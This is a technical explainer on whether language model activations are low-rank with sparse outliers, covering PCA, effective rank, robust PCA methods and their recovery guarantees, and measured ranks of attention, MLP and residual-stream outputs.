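# Low-rank structure in neural network representations and its use for interpretability and anomaly detection

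## What does it mean for activations to be low-rank with sparse outliers?

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers have learned much of what they know about the inside of language models by studying them. Activations have low-rank structure if a small number of directions account for nearly all the variation among them, such as a few dozen directions for lists that are thousands of numbers long. The standard way to find these directions is principal component analysis (PCA). In 1991, Jeffrey Elman used PCA to follow the internal state of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

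In large language models, a few activations (the model's internal values) are enormously larger than the rest and can dominate any summary of them. This motivates the proposal that activations consist of a low-rank part plus sparse outliers. The proposal matters to interpretability, the effort to work out what a model represents, and to anomaly detection, which here means flagging inputs that the model processes unusually.

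### Activations and the activation matrix

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each token. The vector has 1,024 coordinates in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, and 4,096 in the larger Llama-3.1-8B. An activation is any such vector that the network computes between input and output.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that each contain an attention module and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between token positions, while the MLP transforms each position on its own. Neither module overwrites the token's vector. Each computes an output and adds it, so the running vector, called the residual stream, is a sum:

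residual stream after layer ℓ = token embedding + attention outputs of layers 1 to ℓ + MLP outputs of layers 1 to ℓ

Barez and colleagues simplify this equation by leaving out the normalisation step that rescales the vector before it enters each module. Because the vector is a sum, a statement about rank has to specify where in the network it applies. An attention output is one term in the sum, and many terms that each occupy a small subspace can together fill the whole space.

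To study one place in a model, a researcher runs the model on a body of text and records the activation there for every token. Stacking these activations gives the activation matrix, M, which has one row per token and one column per coordinate. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) collect 10 million rows for each place they examine. Like most researchers, they first subtract the average row, so that M describes how tokens differ from one another.

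"Low-rank" can also describe a model's weights, gradients or adapters (small add-ons for fine-tuning), which Balzano, Ding and colleagues (2026) distinguish from low-rank activations in *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation of Large Models*. A model with full-rank weights can still have low-rank activations on a given body of text, because the rank of M depends on the text as well as the network.

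### Directions, singular values and principal components

We can treat each row of M as a point and the whole matrix as a cloud of points. One direction describes most of the spread of a long, thin cloud, while a flat, round cloud needs two. The first principal component (PC1) is the direction in which the mean-centred cloud spreads most. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to all the earlier ones.

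For example, four tokens might have the activations (3, 4), (−3, −4), (6, 8) and (−6, −8). All four points lie on one line through the origin, in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The matrix with these points as rows has rank one, because multiplying that direction by the scores 5, −5, 10 and −10 reproduces every row.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) does the same for any matrix. It factors M as UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions, the diagonal of Σ holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how far the cloud extends in each direction, and U records where each token falls along them. When M is mean-centred, the columns of V are the principal components, and the variance along the k-th component is σₖ²/(n − 1), where n is the number of tokens. The four-token example has a single non-zero singular value, about 15.8.

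Real activations never lie exactly on a line or a plane, so we measure how well a small subspace approximates them. Keeping the r largest singular values and their directions gives the best rank-r approximation in squared error, a classical result that Balzano and colleagues trace to Schmidt in 1907 and to Eckart and Young in 1936. The remaining error is the sum of the squares of the omitted singular values.

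### Three measures of dimension

The most common measure is the share of variance explained by the first k components, which is the sum of their squared singular values divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. A closely related measure is the number of components needed to reach a fixed share, often 90% or 95%. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), a study of how language models encode words and their inflections, some models need only one or two components to reach 50–90% of the variance in their middle layers, while others need hundreds at every depth.

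Effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli introduced in 2007, does not need a threshold. It is the exponential of the entropy −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ = σₖ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) is each singular value's share of the total. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of exactly 4, a single non-zero one gives 1, and four unequal non-zero values give a result in between.

These measures can give very different results. For a matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1, the squares are 100, 1, 1 and 1, so the first component holds 100/103 of the variance, or 97%, and is enough to pass the 90% mark. The effective rank uses the unsquared values, which are 10/13, 1/13, 1/13 and 1/13 of their sum. The entropy of these fractions is 0.79, and its exponential gives an effective rank of about 2.2. The results differ because squaring turns a tenfold difference in singular values into a hundredfold difference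 in variance, so the three smaller components add little to the variance but still raise the effective rank.

The first component holds 97% of the variance in these data, but the other three directions are equally strong, so the remainder has an effective rank of exactly 3 and is not low-rank. Real spectra can be similar to this toy one. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that PC1 holds between 70% and 99.9% of the variance of the residual stream in the middle layers of the ten models they studied. They call the variance outside PC1 "content variance", and a claim about rank is much more informative if it covers that part separately.

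Papers also differ in how they compute effective rank. Some, including *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), compute the entropy from the squared singular values, which lowers the effective rank of the toy spectrum from 2.2 to 1.2. On a real model the gap can reach two orders of magnitude. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) measured both versions on about 31,000 tokens at layer 14 of 28 in Qwen3-0.6B, first on the raw activations and then after rescaling every token's vector to the same length.

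| | Toy spectrum 10, 1, 1, 1 | Layer 14, raw | Layer 14, tokens rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in the first component | 97% | 99.5% | 5.8% |
| Effective rank from singular values | 2.2 of 4 | 121 of 1,024 | 782 of 1,024 |
| Effective rank from variances | 1.2 of 4 | 1.06 of 1,024 | 309 of 1,024 |

The same layer can therefore be measured as having one dimension, about 120, or close to 800. Rescaling changes the result so much because a few tokens have far longer vectors than the rest, and it keeps them from dominating the measurement. This is a distortion if those lengths are of interest, and a correction otherwise.

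Centring the activations, which means subtracting their average, can also change whether effective rank appears to rise or fall during training. Without centring, the matrix contains the average activation as an extra direction, often a strong one. This makes little difference at layer 14, where the effective rank is 120 without centring and 121 with it. But when Wang damaged copies of the model by fine-tuning them at too high a learning rate, the centred effective rank fell in all three runs, while the uncentred one rose in two of them.

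In this report, "effective rank" means the version computed from singular values of mean-centred activations, unless the text says otherwise.

### Entries, tokens and coordinates

Like "low-rank," the term "sparse outliers" is imprecise unless one specifies what is sparse. The extreme values in the table can be in scattered cells, a few rows, or a few columns.

Scattered cells are individual entries, each at one token and one coordinate. The best-known examples are massive activations, which are huge values that recur at a few fixed coordinates on a few tokens. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as large in absolute terms and locally sparse relative to the values around them.

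An outlier row is a token whose activation as a whole does not fit the pattern of the rest. Statisticians usually store data points as columns, so the "column-sparse" matrix in *Robust Subspace Learning* (2017), a review of the field, corresponds to a few outlier rows here. An outlier row need not contain any extreme value, so a search for large numbers can miss it. In the four-token example, a fifth token at (4, −3) would have entries of the same size as those of (3, 4) but would lie at right angles to the line containing the other tokens.

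An outlier column is a coordinate that is large on every token. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*, call these "channel-wise outliers" and distinguish them from "massive spikes", their name for massive activations. *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (2025) makes the same distinction between "systematic" and "massive" outliers. Both papers are about quantization, the storage of a model's numbers at low precision, where extreme values cause problems. Chen and colleagues reconcile the conflicting names in an appendix. If an outlier column has nearly the same value on every token, subtracting the average row removes it. If its value varies strongly from token to token, it remains as a direction of high variance and will be one of the leading components in PCA.

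The choice among the three affects what a method can find. *D-SLR* (Szolnoky, 2026), a paper on compressing matrices, sorts existing decompositions by whether their sparse part consists of entries or whole rows, and most can handle only one of the two. A method built for scattered entries has no natural way to separate out a token that is unusual in all 4,096 coordinates.

### The sparsity of a sparse autoencoder

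Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), one of the main tools of interpretability, are sparse in a different sense from sparse outliers. An SAE is a small network trained to reconstruct activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few directions at a time. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), an encoder computes a score for each dictionary entry, or latent, from the activation x. A rule called TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero. A decoder then multiplies each remaining score by its latent's direction and adds up the results to give the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². The largest dictionary in the paper has 16 million latents and was trained on the residual stream of GPT-4.

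The code is sparse, since nearly all of its 16 million scores are zero, but the activation is not. Barez and colleagues say this explicitly, and it follows from how the decoder works. A typical dictionary direction has non-zero values in all coordinates, so even an activation built from a single latent fills its entire row of M. A sparse outlier, by contrast, is a departure that affects only a few cells, rows or columns of M.

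A sparse code does not imply low rank. Suppose each token uses 64 latents, as in most of the experiments by Delisle and Tan. Each activation then lies in a 64-dimensional subspace, apart from a constant offset, but different tokens use different latents, and these subspaces together can span the full space. Low rank is the stronger condition that one small subspace contains the activations of all tokens. So an SAE working well on a layer is not evidence that the layer's activations are low-rank.

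### The hypothesis and its two uses

With these terms the proposal fits on one line:

M = L + S + noise

L is a matrix whose rank is far below the number of coordinates. S is zero except in a few places, where it may be arbitrarily large. The noise affects every entry but is small in total. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2010) studied this model in *Stable Principal Component Pursuit*, for data such as images and users' ratings. Ordinary PCA is designed for the model without S, and a single bad entry in S can make it fail completely. In the small example, replacing the 4 in the first token with 1,000 moves the first component from the direction (0.6, 0.8) to within a quarter of a degree of the second coordinate axis, so that it describes only the bad entry. Robust PCA methods try to recover L despite S.

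Someone interpreting a model mainly wants L. No operation in the residual stream singles out its individual coordinates, as Barez and colleagues explain, so directions are the natural objects to interpret. If fifty directions sufficed for the 31,000 tokens at Qwen's layer 14, a researcher could examine those instead of 1,024 coordinates, and could store L using about 5% as many numbers as the full matrix. Separating out S first would keep those directions from being wasted on a few very large values.

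A person screening inputs cares more about what is left after subtracting L. They fit the subspace to activations from ordinary inputs, then measure how far each new activation lies from it. The token at (4, −3) is 5 units from the line, while the ordinary tokens lie on it. Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2010), in *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit*, treated identifying misfit points as a goal in itself, with finance and bioinformatics in mind. The robust fit matters here as well, because misfit rows in the reference data pull the shared directions towards themselves and so look less anomalous.

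The usual metric for such a detector is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen anomaly above a randomly chosen normal input. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. If two anomalies score 9 and 4 and three normal inputs score 5, 2 and 1, the anomaly scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

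A token can also be unusual while lying within the subspace. A token at (300, 400) would lie exactly on the line, but fifty times as far out as the farthest token in the example that defined the line. A detector that measured only distance to the line would give it a score of zero.

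## When can a low-rank part and a sparse part be told apart?

A single bad entry misled PCA in the earlier four-token example because PCA minimises squared error. An entry wrong by 1,000 adds a million to the squared error, so PCA fits that entry closely and fits almost all the others less well. PCA gives the best possible estimate when the errors are small, independent and Gaussian, as Lin, Chen and Ma (2010) point out in *The Augmented Lagrange Multiplier Method for Exact Recovery of Corrupted Low-Rank Matrices*.

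A four-by-four example shows the damage. Let every entry of L be 1, so every row points along (1, 1, 1, 1), and let S be zero except for a 4 in the top left corner. Their sum M has a 5 in that corner and 1s everywhere else. (This example omits centring, which would reduce L to zero.) The nonzero singular values of M are 6 and 2, and its leading direction is (3, 1, 1, 1), which is 30 degrees from the true one. As the corner entry grows, the leading direction approaches (1, 0, 0, 0), which describes only the error.

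In a larger matrix, a bad entry has to be larger to produce a stronger direction than a shared pattern does. Wang's sample from Qwen3-0.6B has 31,000 tokens and 1,024 coordinates. In a matrix of that size, a rank-one pattern whose entries are all +1 or −1 has a singular value of √(31,000 × 1,024), or about 5,600. A single entry larger than that therefore produces a stronger direction than a pattern that every token shares.

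The simplest remedy is to cap extreme values before running PCA, which statisticians call winsorizing. *Subspace Recovery in Winsorized PCA* (2025) proves that the subspace computed from capped data stays close to the one clean data would give. But someone has to choose the cap, and capping alters every extreme value, including the correct ones.

### Principal component pursuit

A more ambitious approach is to look for the L of lowest rank and the S with the fewest non-zero entries that add up to M. That search is intractable for matrices of any size. Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, replaced both counts with sums and called the result principal component pursuit (PCP):

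minimise ‖L‖\* + λ‖S‖₁ subject to L + S = M

The nuclear norm ‖L‖\* is the sum of the singular values of L, and ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of S. Both are convex, so any local minimum of the problem is also a global minimum. The weight λ sets the trade-off between the two parts. For n tokens and d coordinates, the recommended value is λ = 1/√max(n, d), so λ doesn't need to be tuned.

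With this weighting, structure tends to end up in the part where its penalty is smaller. For 31,000 tokens and 1,024 coordinates, λ is about 1/176. A lone entry of size 1,000 has a penalty of 1,000 in L but only 5.7 in S. The pattern of +1s and −1s has a penalty of about 5,600 in L and about 180,000, or 32 times as much, in S.

### One round of the algorithm

General-purpose convex solvers cope with matrices of only about 100 rows and columns, so Lin and colleagues developed a faster method that updates L and S in turn. It also keeps a running total, Z, of what L and S have so far failed to explain. S and Z can both start at zero. With a fixed threshold τ, each round has three steps:

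1. Compute the SVD of M − S + Z, subtract τ from every singular value, and set any that become negative to zero. The result is the new L. This step is called singular value thresholding.
2. Compute M − L + Z and move every entry towards zero by λτ, stopping at zero. The result is the new S. This step is called soft thresholding.
3. Add M − L − S to Z, so that the next round pushes harder wherever the fit is still wrong.

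In the four-by-four example λ is 1/2, and τ = 2 is a convenient choice. Step 1 turns the singular values 6 and 2 into 4 and 0. The new L has a 3 in the corner, 1s in the rest of the first row and column, and 1/3 everywhere else. Subtracting it from M leaves 2 in the corner, 0 in the rest of the first row and column, and 2/3 elsewhere. Step 2 moves these values towards zero by λτ = 1, so S has a 1 in the corner and 0 elsewhere. After one round, the nonzero entry of S is in the right position but has only a quarter of the right value. Further rounds converge to the exact answer, with 1s throughout L and a 4 in the corner of S.

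The SVD takes most of the time. Candès and colleagues needed 806 rounds and about 43 minutes on a desktop computer of the time to separate the moving people from the background in 200 frames of airport video, a 25,344 by 200 matrix. Newer methods are often nonconvex. *Robust Principal Component Analysis via ℓ0 Alternating Minimization* (2026) uses a truncated SVD for L and hard thresholding, which leaves the large entries at full size. This removes the shrinkage bias, but the user has to set a limit on the rank.

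A solver of this kind returns an L and an S for any matrix, even one that is not the sum of a low-rank part and a sparse part. When *SALAAD* (2026) applied robust PCA to the weights of ordinarily trained language models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, the "low-rank" parts had high effective rank and the "sparse" parts were only moderately sparse. This result is for weights, but the rank of L and the sparsity of S also need checking after every decomposition of activations.

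### Matrices that no method can separate

Suppose M has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros everywhere else. It has rank one, so it could be all L, but it also has only one non-zero entry, so it could equally be all S. No method can determine which is correct from M alone. PCP would assign the entry to S because λ is less than 1, but that choice depends on how PCP weights the two penalties and isn't evidence of where the entry came from.

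An outlier column raises a similar problem. If one coordinate has the value a on all n tokens and the rest of the matrix is zero, the penalty for putting the column in L is a√n. The penalty for putting it in S is λna, which is also a√n when there are at least as many tokens as coordinates. Dividing the value a between L and S in any proportion gives the same total penalty. Candès and colleagues give a worse case, in which a column of S is the negative of the same column of L. The column is then zero in the sum, so its original values can't be recovered.

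To exclude such cases, the theory requires L to be incoherent, meaning that its singular vectors are spread out. If L has rank r and SVD UΣVᵀ, the conditions are

- ‖Uᵀeᵢ‖² ≤ μr/n for every token i
- ‖Vᵀeⱼ‖² ≤ μr/d for every coordinate j
- |(UVᵀ)ᵢⱼ| ≤ √(μr/(nd)) for every entry

where eᵢ and eⱼ are the unit vectors that pick out one token or one coordinate. The quantity ‖Vᵀeⱼ‖² measures how much of coordinate axis j lies inside the low-rank subspace, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. Its average over the coordinates is always r/d, so the second condition limits the worst coordinate to μ times the average. The first condition does the same for tokens.

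μ = 1 means perfect spread, as in the matrix of 1s, and μ is as large as it can be for the single-entry matrix. For a 50-dimensional subspace of 1,024 coordinates, the squared length of a coordinate axis's projection onto the subspace averages about 0.05, and μ reaches 20 if the subspace contains one of the axes. A principal component that consists almost entirely of one extreme coordinate would have this effect.

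### The recovery theorem

Incoherence rules out an L that looks sparse. An S that looks low-rank is the other danger, and Candès and colleagues exclude it by assuming that the positions of the corrupted entries are random, with every set of m positions equally likely. Their theorem, for n ≥ d, says that PCP then recovers both L and S exactly, with probability at least 1 − c/n¹⁰, provided that

rank(L) ≤ ρᵣ d / (μ (log n)²) and m ≤ ρₛ nd

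Here c, ρᵣ and ρₛ are fixed positive constants whose values the theorem does not give. The second limit allows a constant share of all entries to be wrong, by any amount and with any pattern of signs, as long as their positions are random.

For 31,000 tokens and 1,024 coordinates, d/(log n)² is about 9.6, so the theorem guarantees recovery of at most nine directions, even with perfect spread and ρᵣ = 1. PCP can work at higher ranks in practice. Zhou and colleagues recovered simulated matrices whose rank was a tenth of their size, with a tenth of the entries corrupted and noise added to every entry. For activations, the theorem is therefore more useful as a guide to what can go wrong than as a way to calculate the permitted rank.

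The assumption that the sparse entries are at random positions is harder to accept, because massive activations recur at a few fixed coordinates. The airport video also violates this assumption, since a person covers a connected patch of pixels, yet PCP still separated the moving pedestrians well. But PCP put one person who stood still throughout the clip in L, with the background, because an outlier that stays in the same place is a rank-one pattern.

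Recent work has not settled when the two parts can be told apart. *Certifying optimality in nonconvex robust PCA* (2026) still assumes incoherence and random positions, while *Transformed ℓ1 Regularizations for Robust Principal Component Analysis* (2025) comments that such conditions "may be too restrictive to be realistic".

Some theorems do not assume randomness. *Rank-Sparsity Incoherence for Matrix Decomposition* (2009) gave an early deterministic condition and stressed that the pattern of the corrupted entries matters as well as their number. Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2010) sharpened this condition in *Robust Matrix Decomposition with Outliers*. They limit the fraction of corrupted entries in each row and each column to an amount proportional to 1/r. *Conformalized Robust Principal Component Analysis* (2026) also relies on a limit per row and column.

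Dropping the assumption of randomness reduces the number of corrupted entries allowed by roughly a factor of the rank. With 31,000 tokens, 1,024 coordinates, rank 50 and perfect spread, the explicit constants in Hsu and colleagues allow about 41 corrupted tokens at any one coordinate and one corrupted coordinate in any one token. The guarantee can therefore still hold when corruption recurs at the same coordinate, provided it affects few enough tokens.

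### When whole tokens are corrupted

For tokens whose entire activation is wrong, Xu and colleagues devised outlier pursuit, which changes only the second term of PCP's objective:

minimise ‖L‖\* + λ · (sum of the lengths of the rows of S) subject to L + S = M

Since the penalty depends on the length of a row, an anomaly spread over all 1,024 coordinates is penalized no more than one of the same length concentrated in a single coordinate. Rotating all the activations together changes neither the row lengths nor the singular values, so the result, unlike PCP's, does not depend on the choice of axes. That suits the residual stream, where no operation singles out individual coordinates.

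Outlier pursuit exactly recovers the subspace of the uncorrupted tokens and identifies every outlier that lies outside that subspace. It does not recover L at the corrupted tokens, because their original values are completely lost. The method doesn't require the corrupted positions to be random or L to be spread over coordinates, but L must be spread over tokens, because a direction that only one token uses looks the same as an outlier.

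The guarantee holds if the share γ of corrupted tokens satisfies

γ/(1 − γ) ≤ 9/(121μr)

With perfect spread, this allows nearly 7% of tokens to be outliers at rank 1 and 0.15% at rank 50, or 46 tokens out of 31,000. To set λ, which is 3/(7√(γn)) in the theorem, the user also needs an upper bound on the number of outliers.

Xu and colleagues show that without further assumptions no method can succeed once γ reaches 1/(r + 1), which is about 2% at rank 50. For example, if the tokens form 51 equal groups, each along its own direction, then any 50 of the groups fill a 50-dimensional subspace and make the remaining group look like the outliers. The data can't determine which group that should be. Outlier pursuit's limit scales with rank in the same way, so a better method could improve only the constant and the dependence on μ.

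Real data may contain both bad entries and bad rows. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) describes cellPCA, which handles both by using a loss that limits the influence of any single entry or row.

### When every entry is noisy

The guarantees so far assume that L and S add up to M exactly. Stable principal component pursuit, from Zhou and colleagues, keeps the objective of PCP but requires only that ‖M − L − S‖, the square root of the summed squared differences, be at most a chosen noise level δ. The conditions on incoherence, rank and random positions stay the same. Exact recovery is lost, and in its place comes a bound for n-by-n matrices:

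‖L̂ − L‖² + ‖Ŝ − S‖² ≤ Cn²δ²

where L̂ and Ŝ are the estimates and C is a constant. The factor n² makes this very loose. In simulations with 200-by-200 matrices of rank 10 and a fifth of the entries corrupted, the typical error was only about twice that of an "oracle" that knew the corrupted positions and the subspace in advance. Zhou and colleagues themselves suspected that their analysis lost a factor of n.

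*Bridging Convex and Nonconvex Optimization in Robust PCA* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2020) closed most of the gap. It proved that, for random noise and a well-conditioned, incoherent L of constant rank, a closely related convex program has an error proportional to σ√n, where σ is the size of the noise in each entry. No method can achieve a better rate, even when given S. The proof allows outliers in up to about 1/log n of the entries.

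It also assumes that each outlier is equally likely to be positive or negative. The noise-free theorem doesn't need this assumption, but the original proof for stable pursuit relied on it implicitly. Chen, Fan and colleagues show that if every outlier equals +5σ and the positions are random, the error for large matrices can be √n/log n times larger than it should be. In this case S has a positive average, which amounts to a constant added to every entry of M. A constant matrix has rank one, and what remains of S after subtracting its average is no larger than the noise, so the program puts the constant into L.

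This example depends on outliers only a few times larger than the noise, so it does not apply directly to massive activations, which are far larger. But massive activations keep nearly the same value each time they occur, so the random-sign assumption is false for them.

Outlier pursuit also has a version for noisy data, which finds the subspace and the outliers approximately. The permitted share of outliers drops by a factor of about eight, to 5 tokens out of 31,000 at rank 50.

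### Approximation without a true decomposition

All of these theorems assume that a true L and S exist. Szolnoky drops that assumption and looks for the best approximation of a given matrix. His method, D-SLR, either stores a row exactly or fits it with the shared low-rank part. This restriction does not increase the smallest achievable squared error. If S has to store something for a row, it can store the whole row, and setting that row of L to zero cannot raise the rank of L. The argument fails for scattered entries, because setting single entries of L to zero usually raises its rank.

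D-SLR also computes a lower bound on the error of any solution with rank r and k stored rows. One such bound is the error of the best approximation of rank r + k, because L and the stored rows together have at most that rank. Another is the error of plain rank-r PCA minus the sum of the squared lengths of the k longest rows, because storing a row reduces the error by at most its squared length. Both bounds hold for every matrix, without conditions on incoherence or the positions of the outliers.

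D-SLR scored within 1% of the best method on all 945 synthetic matrices, using about as much computation as 2.5 SVDs. Outlier pursuit with tuned weights did so on 94% of them and needed 98 SVDs. The tests on language models used embedding tables, which are weights, but activation matrices have the same tall shape, which suits the method. With 31,000 tokens, 1,024 coordinates and rank 50, storing one more direction takes as many numbers as storing about 33 more rows. The bounds guarantee only how good the approximation is, not that the stored tokens differ in kind from the others.

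### When plain PCA is enough

Sparse corruption does not always call for a robust method. In *Sparse corruption in low-rank matrix inference* (Adomaityte, Sicuro and Vivo, 2025), a symmetric N-by-N matrix consists of a rank-one signal of strength θ and a sparse noise matrix. In the case with exact formulas, every row of the noise has c entries equal to 1 and zeros elsewhere. If the signal's components have unit variance, the leading eigenvector begins to carry information about the signal at

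θ = c(c − 2)/(c − 1)

With four corrupted entries per row, the threshold is about 2.67. Below it, the leading eigenvector has no overlap with the signal. Just above it, the squared overlap jumps to 0.6 (1 would be perfect recovery).

Between 1.15 and 2.67 the signal is present in the second eigenvector instead. The corruption's entries are all positive, which gives it a direction of its own, and this direction becomes the leading eigenvector. Someone who kept only the leading component would therefore miss the signal. The model has a single signal direction and bounded corruption, which makes it simpler than any activation matrix, so its thresholds do not transfer. But the result is a reason to check components beyond the first before concluding that PCA has failed.

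### What activations would have to satisfy

For the recovery theorems to apply to an activation matrix, the following would have to hold:

- **A low-rank core.** After removing the outliers, one subspace of far fewer than d dimensions contains the activations of all tokens, up to small noise. Every theorem here needs this.
- **Directions that many tokens share.** No direction of the subspace depends on a handful of tokens. PCP, stable pursuit and outlier pursuit all need this.
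- **Directions spread over coordinates.** No principal component lies almost entirely on one or two coordinates. PCP and stable pursuit need this, and outlier pursuit does not.
- **Scattered extreme entries.** For PCP and stable pursuit, the positions are random. Under the alternative of Hsu and colleagues they may be fixed, but no token and no coordinate has more than a small share of them.
- **Few outlier tokens.** For outlier pursuit, their share stays below about 0.07/(μr), and they lie outside the subspace. Repeated copies of one unusual vector each count towards the share.
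- **Outliers with balanced signs.** The sharp error bound for noisy data needs positive and negative outliers to be equally likely.

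## Are the activations of language models close to low-rank?

Every recovery theorem requires a low-rank core, and whether language models have one has to be measured. "Activations are low-rank" can mean that a few directions account for most of the variance, that a few directions are enough for the model to behave normally, or that a few directions are enough on a narrow set of inputs, such as a single prompt or a single kind of task.

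A coordinate's variance can be unrelated to its effect on the model's behaviour. Suppose one coordinate ranges from −100 to 100 but no later layer uses it, while another ranges from −1 to 1 and determines whether the answer is yes or no. The first coordinate holds 99.99% of the variance, but removing it would not change the model's output.

A few directions often capture most of the variance in the residual stream, and the first principal component alone can be enough. This does not determine how many directions are needed to capture the rest of the variance, or how many the model uses.

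### Attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream

Wang and colleagues collected 10 million activations of each type from models in several families, including GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen3. Most of the text came from SlimPajama, a mixture of English web pages, code and scientific papers. They discarded activations whose length was more than five standard deviations from the mean, because a few extreme activations can inflate the variance along some directions.

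Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the number of coordinates, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 coordinates, the effective rank was about 2,520 for the attention output and 3,610 for the residual stream. Effective ranks for the attention output had a standard deviation of 0.4 across five separate samples of 10 million tokens, so sampling error is negligible here.

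So attention outputs have lower rank than the other two, but 2,520 directions is still far more than principal component pursuit can provably recover. For a matrix of 10 million tokens and 4,096 coordinates, its theorem covers at most 15 directions, even under ideal conditions.

To study behaviour, Wang and colleagues replaced the activation at one place with its projection onto the top k singular directions and let the model continue from there. They measured the effect on the loss, the model's error in predicting the next token:

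fraction of loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with k directions) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

"Loss with zeros" is the loss after setting the whole activation at that place to zero. Recovering 99% took 39.1% of the directions for attention outputs (about 1,600 in Llama-3.1-8B), 95.3% for MLP outputs (about 3,900) and 96.9% for the residual stream (about 3,970).

The 99% mark is stricter for attention outputs than for the residual stream. Zeroing one layer's attention output leaves the rest of the residual stream intact, while zeroing the residual stream deletes everything the model has computed so far. The missing 1% is therefore a smaller amount of loss for attention outputs, and allowing the same absolute loss in all three cases would probably widen the gap.

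The ranking also has exceptions. The table shows effective ranks from the middle layers of other models, with each rank as a share of all coordinates in brackets. The text is SlimPajama unless the row lists another source.

| Model and text | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 515 (67%) | 703 (92%) | 656 (85%) |
| Pythia-160m | 434 (57%) | 594 (77%) | 662 (86%) |
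| Pythia-2.8b | 1,670 (65%) | 2,252 (88%) | 2,327 (91%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,122 (44%) | 1,485 (58%) | 990 (39%) |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese text | 2,356 (58%) | 3,558 (87%) | 3,140 (77%) |
| Qwen3-8B, GitHub code | 2,410 (59%) | 3,495 (85%) | 2,000 (49%) |

In Qwen3-4B, and in Qwen3-8B on code, the residual stream has a lower effective rank than the attention output. This may be because the filter did not remove every extreme activation. The largest activations inflate the standard deviation, so other large ones can stay under the filter's limit of five standard deviations. In the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, a few very long vectors sharply lower the effective rank, but Wang and colleagues do not test whether this explains the result in the larger models.

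### Why attention outputs have lower rank

Each attention layer runs several heads in parallel. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads per layer, and each produces a vector of 128 numbers for every token. Joined end to end, these vectors form a matrix Z with 4,096 columns. A learned matrix, the output projection Wᴼ, then maps Z to the attention output O:

O = Z Wᴼ

The sizes don't force O to have low rank, since 32 × 128 is exactly 4,096. To find out where the low rank comes from, Wang and colleagues split the variance of O along any unit direction e into two factors:

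Var(Oe) = Var(Zv̂) · ‖v‖², where v = Wᴼe and v̂ = v/‖v‖

The factor Var(Zv̂) is the variance of the heads' outputs along v̂, and ‖v‖² measures how much the projection scales that direction. The spectrum of O closely follows the contribution of Z for the leading directions. Its steep fall for the weakest directions comes mainly from Wᴼ, which shrinks them further.

Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because heads write into overlapping subspaces. For example, suppose two heads each produce one number, and the numbers are independent with variance 1, so Z has an effective rank of 2. If one head writes along (1, 0) and the other along (0.8, 0.6), the sum has variances of 1.8 and 0.2 along its two principal components. The output still has rank 2, but 90% of its variance lies in one direction and its effective rank is about 1.75.

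The explanation based on overlap is intuitive but untested, and it does not explain why training produces such a projection. The low rank of attention outputs causes sparse autoencoders trained on them to end up with many latents that never activate.

### What a nonlinearity does to rank

A linear map such as Wᴼ cannot raise the rank of its input, but a nonlinear function can. ReLU, a common choice in neural networks, replaces every negative number with zero. Take four tokens with these values before and after ReLU:

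| Before | After |
|---|---|
| (0, −1, −2) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 0, −1) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| (3, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 1) |

Before ReLU, the points lie on a straight line, each one step of (1, 1, 1) from the last, so their mean-centred matrix has rank one. After ReLU, the steps are (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), which are linearly independent, so the rank is three. With more coordinates, each crossing zero at a different point, activations that depend on a single underlying quantity can have a rank as high as the number of coordinates.

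An MLP applies a nonlinearity between two linear maps, which may be why its outputs have high effective rank. But Wang and colleagues decomposed only the attention output, so this explanation is a guess. In Llama-3.1-8B, the MLP outputs of the last two layers are an exception, with low effective rank and many unused latents. Nonlinearities can also lower rank. For example, ReLU maps all vectors whose entries are all negative to zero.

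Low rank in one part of a network need not carry over to another. Balzano and colleagues note that a low-rank adapter has a low-rank effect on activations only until the next nonlinear function. They add that the theory of why training produces low-rank structure is almost entirely limited to deep linear networks, which have no nonlinearities.

### Evidence from compression

Results from research on model compression seem more favourable. Yu and Wu (2023) reported that the activations of large transformers were much closer to low-rank than the weights. In *Lillama*, Sy, Cerisara and Illina (2024) found that activations had a much lower stable rank than weight matrices in Mistral-7B, Phi-2 and Falcon-Mamba, a model without attention. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value.

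Stable rank is a poor measure for this purpose because it is the reciprocal of the leading direction's share of the total. If that share is 99%, the stable rank is about 1.01, whether the remaining 1% occupies one direction or a thousand. A single very strong direction in the activations could therefore produce the whole difference that Sy and colleagues found.

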